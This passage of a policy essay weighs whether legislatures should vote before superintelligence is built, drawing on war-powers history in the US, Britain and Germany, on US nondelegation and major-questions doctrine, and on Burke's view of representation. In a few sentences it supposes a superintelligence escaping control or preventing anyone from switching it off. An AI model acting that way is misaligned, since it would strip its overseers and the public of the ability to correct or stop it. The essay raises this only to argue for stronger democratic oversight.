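Nevada's experience is harder to apply, because superintelligence would have no host town. The local veto that the Data Center Moratorium Act calls for would protect residents from higher electricity bills or water shortages, but not from a system that escaped control in another state. The people most like the Nevadans of 2002 may be those in other countries, who have no seats in Congress. Nevada fought back by suing and refusing water permits, but a foreign government that thought Congress had endangered its citizens might use sanctions, cyberattacks or worse.

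Both countries also show how cost can make a later refusal harder. Under the new Finnish law, set out in Eduskunta's *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 110/2026 vp* (2026), the state must pay reasonable compensation for direct construction costs if it refuses an operating licence solely because the plant is not in line with the good of society. This is fair to a company that has followed the law, but it makes a late refusal expensive, as Austria found when its voters rejected a finished reactor in 1978.

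The US government has since tried to limit its liability. Its amended contract for new reactors may let it wait generations before collecting the waste, which could reduce or remove that liability, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy (2026). A superintelligence statute could avoid the problem by stating that companies invest at their own risk until the legislature has voted. Otherwise legislators might approve a system they doubted because the state could not afford to refuse it.

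## Do votes on going to war restrain governments?

A government can start a war within hours and cannot undo the deaths it causes. Legislatures have claimed a say in that decision for centuries, so war provides the longest record of what happens when a government needs consent for a dangerous act it badly wants to take. The United States, Britain and Germany follow different rules, and their records suggest that a rule's wording matters less than who can enforce it.

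### The sixty-day limit

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, which it last used in 1942. President Truman fought in Korea without a vote, and Presidents Johnson and Nixon fought in Vietnam under a loosely worded resolution. Congress responded by enacting the War Powers Resolution over Nixon's veto on 7 November 1973, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution*.

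Under the War Powers Resolution, the President should consult Congress "in every possible instance" before using force, and must report to it within 48 hours of sending troops into hostilities (Brookings, *Reference Sheet on Presidential War Powers*, 2020). If Congress has not declared war or authorized the fighting within 60 days of that report, the President must stop, although a President who is already withdrawing troops can take 30 more days to keep them safe (Bangor Daily News, 2026). Congress can also order an earlier withdrawal by a concurrent resolution, which both houses pass without sending it to the President.

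On paper, a war ends if Congress does nothing. But the President can fight for two months before needing its consent, and the law does not define "hostilities".

President Obama's lawyers used that gap in 2011, when American aircraft were still helping to bomb Libya after the sixtieth day. The State Department's legal adviser, Koh (2011), argued in *Libya and War Powers* that the operation did not amount to hostilities because the mission was limited, American forces were in little danger, escalation was unlikely and the military means were modest. He relied partly on a 1975 letter in which government lawyers took "hostilities" to mean that American units were "actively engaged in exchanges of fire".

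Koh was right that Congress had deliberately left "hostilities" vague, but his argument is hard to accept because he also told senators, in *Questions for the Record* (2011), that American forces were in an "armed conflict" under international law. The House committee that worked on the 1973 law had replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because it thought "hostilities" was somewhat broader. Lawyers at the Justice and Defense Departments had disagreed with Koh's argument, and Obama overruled them, according to a newspaper report discussed in emptywheel's *The Charlie-Savage-Used-to-Be-Richard-Lugar’s-Intern SFRC Libya Hearing*. In June the House voted 295 to 123 against authorizing the operation. The same day it rejected a bill to restrict the operation's funding, and NATO's campaign continued until the end of October.

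The Trump administration reused the argument in 2025 for its attacks on boats suspected of smuggling drugs. An official quoted in Roll Call's *WH Venezuela strikes fall short of triggering legal limits* (2025) said the strikes came mostly from drones launched too far away for Americans to be at risk. On this reading, the better American weapons protect American troops, the less control Congress has over a war.

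Courts have rarely settled disputes over war powers. Members of Congress sued over the 78-day bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, but the judges ruled that they lacked standing, the right to bring the case. The scholars Bridgeman and Pomper write in *Policy Roundtable* that much of American war law comes from the executive branch's own legal opinions, which the other branches rarely check.

### Twenty-one votes on Iran

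In June 2025 Trump bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and days later the Senate voted 53 to 47 against a resolution to restrain him. A much longer war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The administration notified Congress on 2 March, so the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit expired on 1 May, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Hegseth responds to deadline for Congress to authorize war*.

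On the day of the deadline, Trump wrote to congressional leaders that the hostilities had "terminated" because of a ceasefire in early April, although the US Navy was still blockading Iranian oil tankers. This in effect restarted the countdown to the deadline, according to Axios' *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026). Jalonick, Groves and Kim (2026), in *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply*, report that the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, had no plans for a vote to authorize the war, though at least one Republican senator said he would vote for it if Trump asked.

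Opponents of the war then tried to end it by a vote. The House passed a concurrent resolution in early June, and the Senate agreed to it on 23 June by 50 votes to 48. This was the first time both houses had used a concurrent resolution to order a President out of a war. In 2019 they had passed a joint resolution to end American support for the war in Yemen, but Trump vetoed it (DeCamp 2026, *In Historic First, Congress Passes Concurrent War Powers Resolution*).

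The White House replied that the resolution had no legal force because it never went to the President. The Supreme Court's 1983 ruling against legislative vetoes supports this view. Scott Anderson, a legal scholar at Brookings, said that the executive branch would probably ignore the vote and that it was unclear who could sue (Zengerle, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, 2026). A White House official also said there were no hostilities to withdraw from (ABC News, *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump*, 2026).

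In July Trump declared the ceasefire over, and American airstrikes continued. On 23 July the House voted 214 to 208 to halt the war, but the Senate rejected a similar measure 49 to 47, according to the Associated Press' *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (2026). CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support* (2026) reports that another attempt failed by one vote in September. On 19 November, two weeks after the Republicans lost their majorities in the elections, the Senate rejected another resolution 51 to 48. This was the twenty-first vote on the war, according to a New York Times count cited in Xinhua's *U.S. Senate Republicans block war powers resolution seeking to end Iran war* (2026).

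None of the 21 votes authorized the war. The 1973 law was supposed to make supporters of a war win a majority, but in practice opponents needed one large enough to override a veto. The votes did put members on record, so voters could hold them responsible, but only at an election eight months after the war began.

### Permissions that outlived their wars

Congress did vote before the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and it then struggled to control what it had permitted.

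On 14 September 2001, three days after the attacks on New York and Washington, Congress authorized "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible and anyone who had harboured them. *Authorization For Use Of Military Force in Response to the 9/11 Attacks* (Grimmett 2006) gives the legislative history. The Senate passed the text by 98 votes to 0 and the House by 420 to 1. The White House had asked for authority to prevent any future terrorism against the United States, which Congress refused as too broad.

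Presidents later obtained much of that breadth by interpretation. They used the authorization against al-Shabaab in Somalia and other "associated forces" of al-Qaeda, a phrase that doesn't appear in the text. In 2014 the Obama administration applied the authorization to Islamic State, which had split from al-Qaeda and was fighting it. The Congressional Research Service's *2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force* (2015) describes proposals for a new authorization aimed at Islamic State, but Congress never passed one. The 2001 text has no expiry date, and four presidents have relied on it.

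Congress authorized the use of force against Iraq in October 2002, by 296 votes to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate. The authorization was about Saddam Hussein's government, which fell in April 2003. In January 2020 the first Trump administration nevertheless cited it as part of its legal basis for killing an Iranian general, Qassem Soleimani.

Congress repealed the 2002 authorization for the Iraq War in December 2025, along with the 1991 authorization for the Gulf War. This was the first repeal of a war authorization since 1971, according to Kheel's *Congress inches toward reclaiming war powers with AUMF repeals*. The House had voted for repeal in 2021 and the Senate in 2023, but both attempts failed because the two houses acted in different Congresses, according to JURIST's *US Senate votes to repeal Iraq military authorizations* (2025). The 1991 authorization had achieved its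 purpose within weeks but stayed in force for almost 35 years. Neither repeal affected any current operation, since the 2001 authorization is still the main authority for those operations, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Day America Finally Closed the Book on the Iraq Wars*.

### What members knew before voting on Iraq

The case for invading Iraq rested largely on secret intelligence about its weapons. In early October 2002, about ten days before Congress voted, American intelligence agencies completed an estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The classified version recorded dissent, including the State Department's doubts about the nuclear claim, but the public version left most of this out. Members of Congress could read the full document in a secure room, but the Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators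 had read past the summary.

Inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. In 2004 the Senate's intelligence committee concluded that most of the estimate's main judgments were overstated or unsupported by the evidence. In September 2002 the British government had said in its own dossier that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order. In 2016 the official inquiry led by Sir John Chilcot found that ministers had presented the threat with more certainty than the intelligence justified.

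British MPs voted five months later than Congress and had better evidence. United Nations inspectors were back in Iraq by then, had found no banned stockpiles and had asked for more time. On 18 March 2003, MPs voted 396 to 217 against an amendment that called the case for war unproven, then 412 to 149 to approve the invasion. Independent evidence probably strengthened resistance to the war, but the government still won because it had a majority and the support of the main opposition party.

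Timing also helped the government. More than 40,000 British personnel were already in the region, and the invasion began two days after the vote. For an MP with doubts, voting against the war meant voting to send the troops home in front of the enemy and Britain's closest ally.

### Britain's convention

No British law requires a vote on war, because the power to use the armed forces belongs to the Crown and ministers exercise it. According to the Institute for Government's *Parliamentary approval for military action*, Tony Blair chose to hold the 2003 vote on Iraq, and had indicated that he could not commit troops without the Commons' support. The vote created a political expectation that later governments would also seek the Commons' approval.

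The expectation had its greatest effect on 29 August 2013, when David Cameron wanted to join American strikes on Syria after a chemical attack near Damascus. The Commons rejected his motion by 285 votes to 272, even though the motion promised a second vote before British forces took part. Cameron accepted the result at once. He was the first prime minister since 1782 to lose a vote on military action, according to the Hansard Society's *Does Parliament decide on war*.

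Two days later Obama announced that he would ask Congress for approval. He might well have lost, but Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and neither house voted. The British vote therefore probably helped prevent an American attack as well. People disagree about whether this was the better outcome. Syria surrendered a large declared stockpile, but its forces used chemical weapons again, and President Assad stayed in power for another eleven years.

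The Commons approved attacks on Islamic State in Iraq in 2014 and in Syria in 2015. But in April 2018 Theresa May's government bombed Syrian chemical weapons sites on humanitarian grounds without a vote before or afterwards, and Rishi Sunak did not seek a vote before striking the Houthis in Yemen in January 2024. The Independent judges that the convention of consulting the Commons first has weakened over the past decade. Army Technology reports that a Commons committee wanted ministers who rely on an exception to the convention to make a statement to the House as soon as feasible, which is a much weaker requirement than a vote.

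Backbenchers have tried to turn the convention into law. On 3 March 2026, days after the war on Iran began, the Green MP Ellie Chowns introduced a bill that would require ministers to publish their reasons and a legal assessment before the Commons voted, according to Westminster Brief's *Armed Conflict (Requirements) Bill* (2026). UK Parliament's *Military Action (Parliamentary Approval) (No. 2) Bill* would also require approval before another country used British bases for a war. Both bills, like Sobel's bill on superintelligence, have little chance of passing without the government's help.

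### Germany's prior consent

In July 1994 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the government could send troops on missions outside NATO's territory, but normally only after the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, had approved them by a simple majority.

Under the Parliamentary Participation Act of 2005, the government's request must state the mission's purpose, area, legal basis, maximum number of soldiers, equipment, duration and expected cost. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but cannot amend it. If the government wants more troops or more time, it has to ask again. The Bundestag can also withdraw its consent and bring the soldiers home.

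The Bundestag's consent to small, low-risk missions is automatic unless a parliamentary group or 5% of members ask for a debate within seven days. In an emergency, the government can act first but must seek approval without delay and end the mission if the Bundestag refuses.

German judges enforce the rule, and a parliamentary group can bring a case. In 2008 the court held that the government should have asked the Bundestag before German crews flew surveillance aircraft over Turkey during the Iraq war. The government had called this routine NATO work, but the court decided for itself whether the crews could expect to become involved in fighting. In 2015 it was more lenient, ruling that the government did not need approval after a rescue of civilians from Libya, because the mission had been urgent and had ended before the Bundestag could act.

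The Bundestag did not refuse any request in the first fifteen years of the 2005 Act. Members may approve whatever they receive, or governments may drop or shrink missions they expect members to reject, which no voting record would show. Party discipline also plays a part. In November 2001 Chancellor Gerhard Schröder tied the deployment for the Afghan war to a vote of confidence in his government and won by 336 votes to 326.

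### Does requiring approval reduce the use of force?

Political scientists have tried to measure the effect, with mixed results. Howell and Pevehouse (2005), in *Presidents, Congress, and the Use of Force*, counted American military operations between 1945 and 2000. Presidents used major force less often when the opposing party held more seats in Congress, but this pattern did not hold for minor operations. The finding suggests that presidents anticipate resistance, but it does not show that a formal vote restrains them further, because the legal rules were much the same whichever party controlled Congress.

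*Is There a Parliamentary Peace?* (Wagner 2018) compared democracies whose parliaments can veto military missions with those whose parliaments cannot. Across the interventions from Kosovo in 1999 to the campaign against Islamic State, a veto did not consistently keep countries out. Such comparisons cover only a few wars, and the countries differ in many other ways. Countries that are already reluctant to go to war may be more likely to give their parliaments a veto, which would make the veto look more effective than it is.

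Votes can make a war easier to continue, because an opposition party that has voted for a mission cannot easily attack it later. Lagassé and Mello (2018) studied Canada's and Germany's deployments to Afghanistan and found that governments and opposition parties cooperated to limit public debate.

Individual cases show that a refusal can matter. On 1 March 2003 Turkey's parliament voted on whether to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil. The motion received 264 votes in favour and 250 against, with 19 abstentions, but it needed a majority of those present and fell three votes short. The United States had to abandon its planned northern front, but it still invaded from the south.

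### The same failures with superintelligence

Companies could dispute the meaning of "superintelligence" as presidents have disputed the meaning of "hostilities". Germany's answer is better than a longer definition. The statute could let a minority of legislators challenge a system's classification in court, and let judges decide for themselves whether it was correct. An American version would have to overcome the courts' reluctance to let members of Congress sue, perhaps by letting other people endangered by the system sue instead.

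The 2001 authorization shows that an approval can be stretched beyond what legislators expected when they voted. Permission for "the system and its successors" could likewise cover models nobody had imagined at the time of the vote, especially if the first system designed them. A separate vote for each system would prevent this. The statute could also follow Germany's mandates by limiting each system's computing power, uses and number of copies.

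If a system were already finished or half-finished, legislators would be in the position of British MPs in March 2003, who voted on invading Iraq after troops had been deployed. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, warned in 2011 that leaving Libya early would let Colonel Gaddafi resume attacking civilians. A company could similarly warn, perhaps correctly, that stopping would hand the lead to China. The War Powers Resolution allows a president to act first and requires consent within 60 days, which would be useless for a system that could escape in the first week.

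Emergencies are a harder problem. A government might learn that a rival was months from building superintelligence and say there was no time for a debate. In Germany, soldiers sent abroad in an emergency before the Bundestag votes can usually come home if it refuses approval, but a superintelligence might prevent anyone from switching it off. A statute should therefore have no emergency exception for building one. Instead, the legislature could prepare to meet in secret at short notice, which would take days rather than months.

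The Iraq votes also show why the side asking for permission should not be the only source of evidence. A developer would know more about its own system than anyone else, but it would also have billions of dollars at stake in the vote. The statute could require outside testers to examine the system and report directly to the legislature, including any disagreement among them. It should also set a minimum time between that report and the vote. In 2002, ten days was too short for most senators to read the estimate.

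### Governments fight wars, but companies build AI

The War Powers Resolution is weak largely because the person it restrains also commands the army and the government's lawyers. A private company commands neither. If it trained a banned system, the police could search its offices, prosecutors could charge its managers and a court could order its data centers to shut down. It could not claim a constitutional power to build superintelligence the way presidents claim one to use force. A legislature's ban should therefore restrain a company much better than the Resolution has restrained presidents.

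That advantage depends on the government wanting to enforce the ban. A President who thought the country had to win a race might tell prosecutors not to charge the company, or pardon its managers. The government might also build the system itself, or hire a company to build it for the military, and then claim that the commander in chief needs no permission for a weapon. Congress would then be trying to restrain the President, as it was in its votes on Iran. ControlAI's British draft addresses part of this by binding the Crown. An American statute could also cover federal agencies and their contractors, bar any spending on an unauthorized system, and let state governments sue to enforce the ban.

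## Does US constitutional law already require Congress to decide?

The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and the Supreme Court has developed two doctrines to keep it there. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not delegate its lawmaking power without a principle to guide its use. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims power over a matter of vast importance must show that Congress clearly granted it. Superintelligence is surely such a matter, but these doctrines limit Congress and federal agencies, so they do not require a vote before a private company may build it.

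Neither doctrine requires Congress to decide whether a private company may build superintelligence, because both limit what the executive branch may do without Congress. A private company needs no permission from Congress to do what no law forbids. If anything, the doctrines make superintelligence easier to build at present, since a company could use them in court to overturn a ban that officials had imposed without Congress.

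### How much power can Congress give away?

Since 1928 judges have asked whether Congress gave officials an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has only twice struck down legislation for lacking one, both times in 1935, according to *FCC v. Consumers’ Research*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review. Both cases concerned the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933. One section let the President ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state limits, with no guidance on when to do so. Another let him approve codes of "fair competition" for whole industries, and prosecutors had used one of these codes against a poultry business in Brooklyn.

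In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), the Court came close to reviving the doctrine. Congress had let the Attorney General decide how a new register of sex offenders would apply to people convicted before the law passed. The Court upheld this five to three, but Justice Alito, one of the five, said he was willing to reconsider the test, and the three dissenters wanted a stricter one.

The Supreme Court did not revive the nondelegation doctrine in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Six justices upheld a scheme under which the commission charges telecommunications companies to subsidise services for poor and rural customers. The charge had reached 25.2% of the relevant revenue in early 2022. The statute set no maximum, but it allowed the commission to collect only what was "sufficient" for the programme, and it described who should benefit and which services they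 should receive. Chief Justice Roberts, one of the *Gundy* dissenters, joined the majority.

To pass the test under the 2025 opinion, Congress must make clear the general policy and the limits of the agency's power, with standards definite enough for a court to check whether the agency obeyed them. Congress must give an agency more guidance when its decisions affect the entire national economy than when they settle a technical detail.

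### When does an agency need clearer words?

A major questions case usually begins with an old statute whose words, taken literally, seem to allow what the agency wants to do. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the Court considered whether the Food and Drug Administration could regulate tobacco. The statute defined a drug as an article, other than food, intended to affect the structure or any function of the body, a definition broad enough to cover nicotine. The Court still ruled against the agency, partly because Congress had passed separate laws on tobacco.

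In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that the phrase "best system of emission reduction" did not authorize the Environmental Protection Agency to push the country's power plants away from coal. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), it ruled that the Education Secretary could not use a power to "waive or modify" student loan rules to cancel $430 billion of debt.

President Trump lost on similar grounds in the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). He had imposed tariffs on nearly every trading partner under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a President "regulate" importation during an emergency. Six justices agreed that the law did not authorize tariffs. Only three, Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

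Even Gorsuch and Barrett disagreed about where the doctrine comes from. Barrett treats it as common sense about reading language in context. In her example, a parent hands a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun, which few people would take as permission for two days at an amusement park. Gorsuch replied that the trip fits the instruction, since amusement parks are fun, but goes too far because the babysitter is using someone else's authority and needs clear permission for anything extraordinary. He sees the doctrine as a rule that protects Congress's constitutional role, even when an agency's reading of the words is the more natural one.

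The disagreement could decide a case about AI. Suppose a statute required a department to prevent the loss of human control over advanced AI, and the department used it to ban superintelligence. Barrett might accept the ban if other parts of the statute supported that reading, because she thinks fairly subtle clues can be enough. Gorsuch would probably want Congress to have mentioned a ban.

### Could an agency ban superintelligence under old laws?

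An agency that tried to use the emergency powers law to ban a line of domestic AI research would probably lose in court. The law covers threats that come mainly from outside the United States, and a laboratory in California does not seem to fit that description. In the tariff case, Roberts refused to make an exception for emergency statutes, and he held against the government the fact that no President had used the law for tariffs in half a century. No President has used it to ban a line of domestic AI research either.

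Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, considered whether a President could force developers to submit models for testing, a much weaker measure than a ban. They dismissed the emergency law and the Communications Act of 1934 as poor fits. They also doubted that the Defense Production Act of 1950 would work, because Congress wrote it mainly to make industry supply goods for national defence. LawAI, in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, is more hopeful about using that Act and the export rules for parts of an oversight system, but concludes that a robust system would almost certainly need new legislation.

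On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export rules to order Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. In response, Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), one of the department's two legal grounds was a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

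Lawyers disagreed about whether that was enough. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called the legal basis "novel and uncertain", because a customer who types a question and reads the answer never receives the model itself. Rozenshtein thought the authority plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The magazine War on the Rocks reported that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June and invoked the major questions doctrine. The department withdrew its order a week later, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

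Even an order with doubtful legal authority can therefore make a model unavailable worldwide for more than two weeks, which might be useful in an emergency. But this order concerned foreigners' access to finished models, and export law would give much less support to a ban on training a system in the United States. If a court struck down such a ban, building superintelligence would be lawful again until Congress acted.

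### Could an agency license it under old laws?

A compulsory licence is a ban on building without one, so it needs the same authority from Congress. The Trump administration has avoided the problem by calling its system voluntary. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House executive order of 2 June, lets developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners. The order states that its section on these models does not authorize a mandatory licence.

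*The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) calls the result "a licensing system in disguise", because companies have seen what happened to Anthropic and may expect retaliation if they refuse. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was also describing a de facto licensing system, run under a framework that the administration had not published.

Neither doctrine offers much protection against informal pressure. A company that cooperates has no reason to sue, and a member of the public who objects would struggle to show the personal injury that federal courts require. The same is true of informal approval. Officials could tell a company privately that they had no objection to its training a superintelligence, and a court would have nothing to strike down, because the company never needed their consent. The government could in effect approve superintelligence this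 way without any member of Congress voting on it.

### Could a new law let an agency lift the ban?

If Congress banned superintelligence and explicitly gave the new AI department in the Sanders–Casar bill the power to lift the ban, the major questions doctrine would not prevent the department from using it. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan bill that would explicitly grant a related power, letting the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm".

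Nondelegation would probably not be an obstacle either. Congress could tell the department to permit a system only if independent tests showed that people could control it. That instruction would set a policy and limit the department's discretion, and a judge could check whether the department had the test results. "Strong public buy-in", the other condition in the Statement on Superintelligence, is much vaguer. But the Court has let regulators grant broadcasting licences in the "public interest", so this condition might survive too, particularly if Congress explained how to measure buy-in.

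Congress would have less freedom to leave the decision to private experts. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers make rules for the rest of their industry, and in 2025 it confirmed that private bodies may advise an agency if the agency makes the final decision. Courts might therefore strike down a clause that lifted the ban when a private panel of scientists declared superintelligence safe, especially if AI companies employed the scientists. The panel could still report to the department or to Congress.

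Vague wording would be risky for the department. Officials lost the student loan case even though they were using their power to relax a legal duty. If the superintelligence law let the department "waive or modify" the law's requirements, opponents could argue that these words did not cover ending the whole ban. They would also need to show an injury. Missouri could show one in the loan case because a company it had created to service loans would have lost fees.

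So a carefully written law could let officials authorize superintelligence without another vote in Congress. Congress would have voted only on the rules, perhaps years before anyone had a system to evaluate. The Constitution allows Congress to keep the later decision for itself but does not require it to.

### Could the President order a government project?

A President who wanted the government itself to build superintelligence would raise a different question, because the Constitution gives the President some powers directly. The usual starting point is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him. In a separate opinion that later judges have followed, Justice Robert Jackson described three situations:

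| What Congress has done | The President's power | Example with superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized the action | At its strongest | Congress funds the project by name |
| Neither authorized nor forbidden it | Uncertain, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" | The President uses general funds for defence research |
| Forbidden it | At its weakest | Congress has banned superintelligence for federal agencies too |

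Such a project would probably now fall between the first two rows, because Congress funds military AI research in general but has not authorized superintelligence. A ban that covered the government would move the project to the last row. Presidents seldom win cases in that row, although one did in 2015, in a dispute over how passports should list the birthplace of Americans born in Jerusalem.

The President would also need money, and the Constitution forbids spending from the Treasury unless a law has appropriated it. But members of Congress can appropriate money without knowingly authorizing the project it funds, as most did for the Manhattan Project. The project to build the atomic bomb cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945, and the Army hid its requests among other wartime spending. Secretary of War Henry Stimson told three House leaders about the bomb in February 1944 and a few senators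 that June. Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war contracts, agreed in 1943 to leave the project alone.

A secret project would be somewhat harder to start now. The Defense Department must notify the congressional defence committees of new secret programmes, though it can limit the most sensitive details to the chair and senior opposition member of each committee. Notifying these few leaders does not amount to getting Congress's consent, because they cannot explain the question to other members or to voters. A ban on spending for unauthorized systems could prevent a project from starting without that consent if Congress had to approve each system by name in a public vote.

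### Why the vote must produce a law

Congress could not adopt a simpler check that let officials permit superintelligence unless one house objected, because the Supreme Court ruled against such legislative vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). The House had overturned a decision to let Jagdish Chadha stay in the United States, without holding a debate or a recorded vote. The Court held, by seven votes to two, that one house alone could not change his legal position. Justice White argued in dissent that Congress needed such vetoes to control the powers it had delegated, and noted that they appeared in nearly 200 statutes.

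The Court removed the House's veto but kept the officials' power to let people stay. If a superintelligence law let an agency grant permission subject to a one-house veto, a court could likewise remove the veto and leave the agency free to grant permission without it. To prevent this, the law should provide that the agency loses its power to grant permission if a court strikes down Congress's role.

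A joint resolution of approval avoids the problem because it is a law. Until Congress enacts it, the ban stays in force and nobody's legal position changes. S. 2938 uses such a resolution for changes to its definition of advanced AI. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, pointed out soon after *Chadha* that Congress could get much of the old veto back by letting an agency's decision take effect only once a new law confirmed it.

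The REINS Act (Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny) would apply Breyer's idea to most of the federal government. Under the bill, major rules, including those with an annual economic effect of at least $100 million, would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving them. The House has passed versions several times, including in 2011 and 2023, but none passed the Senate.

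The REINS Act and a superintelligence vote would use the same procedure with nearly opposite effects. Most major rules restrict what companies do, so if Congress did nothing, the REINS Act would usually leave companies freer. Under the REINS Act, a new rule against dangerous AI training would fail unless both houses approved it. But if a ban on superintelligence were already in force, companies would still be barred from building it if Congress did nothing.

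The REINS Act would not guarantee a vote on superintelligence either. It covers general rules but not decisions about a single company, so an agency could probably license one developer without asking Congress. In an emergency, it would also let a major rule take effect for 90 days without Congress's approval, which is long enough to train a model. A superintelligence law would need to cover individual licences and have no emergency exception.

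### Does the reasoning reach further than the doctrines?

Someone can accept all this and still think the justices' reasons support a vote. Barrett expects Congress to make the "big-time policy calls" itself. Roberts stressed the size of the stakes in the tariff case, where the government had cited projections that the tariffs would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion. Building superintelligence could matter far more, so it would be odd to insist on Congress's consent for tariffs but not for superintelligence.

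Gorsuch wrote that once a court lets a President claim a power from a doubtful statute, Congress may find it almost impossible to take back, because the President can veto the attempt. This argument applies especially well to superintelligence, which could be even harder to take back, because even a veto-proof majority in both houses might be unable to shut it down. Gorsuch also defended the slowness of legislation, arguing that a bill needs broad support, so its sponsors have to compromise, and the resulting laws tend to last.

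He traced the major questions doctrine partly to old English cases about companies. In 1786 the King's Bench heard a dispute over forks that the Company of Cutlers had seized from one of its members for shoddy workmanship. Parliament had given the company broad power to regulate its trade, but the judges ruled that confiscating goods was an extraordinary power that Parliament had to grant expressly. The case shows that judges once expected a private body to have the legislature's clear permission before it used an unusual power over other people. It is not a precedent for controlling AI companies, because they do not regulate anyone.

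The analogy is weakest for private companies, the case that matters most. The justices were dividing power between Congress and the executive, and they assumed that private people are free to act unless a law stops them. Nothing in their opinions suggests that a company needs permission because its project is important. Their reasoning is a decent argument for passing a law that reserves the decision to Congress, but a court could not use it in place of that law.

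People who distrust AI regulation can accept this argument too. Londoño, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks compulsory approval before release is a poor way to govern AI. He still wants Congress to replace the White House's informal system with a statute that sets public criteria and limits the regulators' power. Setting rules in advance is less than voting on each system, but he shares the worry that a President now decides with almost no check.

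### Objections to relying on the doctrines

Critics say the major questions doctrine moves power from Congress to the courts. If Congress used broad words so that an agency could handle surprises, judges who demand narrower ones are overriding its choice. Kagan complained in 2022 that the doctrine had "magically" appeared and reflected hostility to the administrative state. Barrett, who shares part of this worry, asked in the tariff case what entitles judges to interfere if the Constitution lets Congress give the President a power. The objection is much weaker against a statute that requires an authorization vote, because Congress would have chosen to keep the decision and judges would only be enforcing that choice.

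Nobody knows exactly which questions are major. *The Major Questions Doctrine*, an article in the California Law Review, points out that the doctrine has no precise definition and urges the Court to apply it sparingly. The cases are of little help with AI, because the sums at stake have ranged from about $50 billion to trillions, and economic cost is a poor measure of a system whose main danger is loss of control. A company planning a large training run could not reliably predict whether a court would uphold an order to stop. A statute that named the activity would remove some of this doubt, though courts would still have to decide which systems it covered.

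Courts may also use the doctrine to strike down rules that protect people. During the pandemic, the Supreme Court used it to block a vaccine requirement that covered 84 million Americans and a pause on evictions. Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* compares the doctrine to a shark waiting for any attempt to regulate AI. Thorlin's *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (2026) argues that the Court's rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

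This is the most serious objection for anyone worried about superintelligence, because the danger may appear in a form that Congress did not foresee. If researchers discovered a much cheaper way to build it, an agency might try to extend the ban to the new method, and a company could reply that Congress had never mentioned that method. A drafter can reduce this risk by giving the agency an explicit, deliberately broad power to extend the ban to new methods, while stating that only a joint resolution of Congress can lift the ban.

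## When does a vote by representatives count as the public's consent?

If a statute left it to the legislature to decide whether superintelligence may be built, a majority of members could lawfully permit it. Their vote would not necessarily mean that the public had consented, because a few hundred politicians might approve a system that most of the people they represent do not want.

### Trustees and delegates

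Political theorists have long debated whether representatives who disagree with their constituents should vote as the constituents wish, as delegates, or follow their own judgment, as trustees.

The best-known defence of the trustee is Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, given on 3 November 1774, when the city elected him to Parliament. Bristol's other new member had said that voters' instructions should bind him. Burke replied that constituents' wishes deserve great weight, but that a representative who sacrifices his judgment to their opinion "betrays, instead of serving you". He thought it made little sense for one group to hear the arguments and another, perhaps 300 miles away, to decide. He also thought members should put the good of the whole nation before local interests.

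Burke's independent voting upset so many people in Bristol that he withdrew from the 1780 election there and took a safe seat from his patron, according to the editor's note to *Mr. Edmund Burke's Speech to the Electors of Bristol*.

British MPs acted as trustees in 1965, when they suspended the death penalty for murder although polls showed that most people wanted to keep it. They made the change permanent in 1969, but support for the death penalty in the British Social Attitudes survey did not fall below half until 2014. In the meantime, voters could elect MPs who wanted to restore it, and the Commons voted on the question several times. If MPs approved superintelligence against public opinion, voters might have no such chance to reverse the decision.

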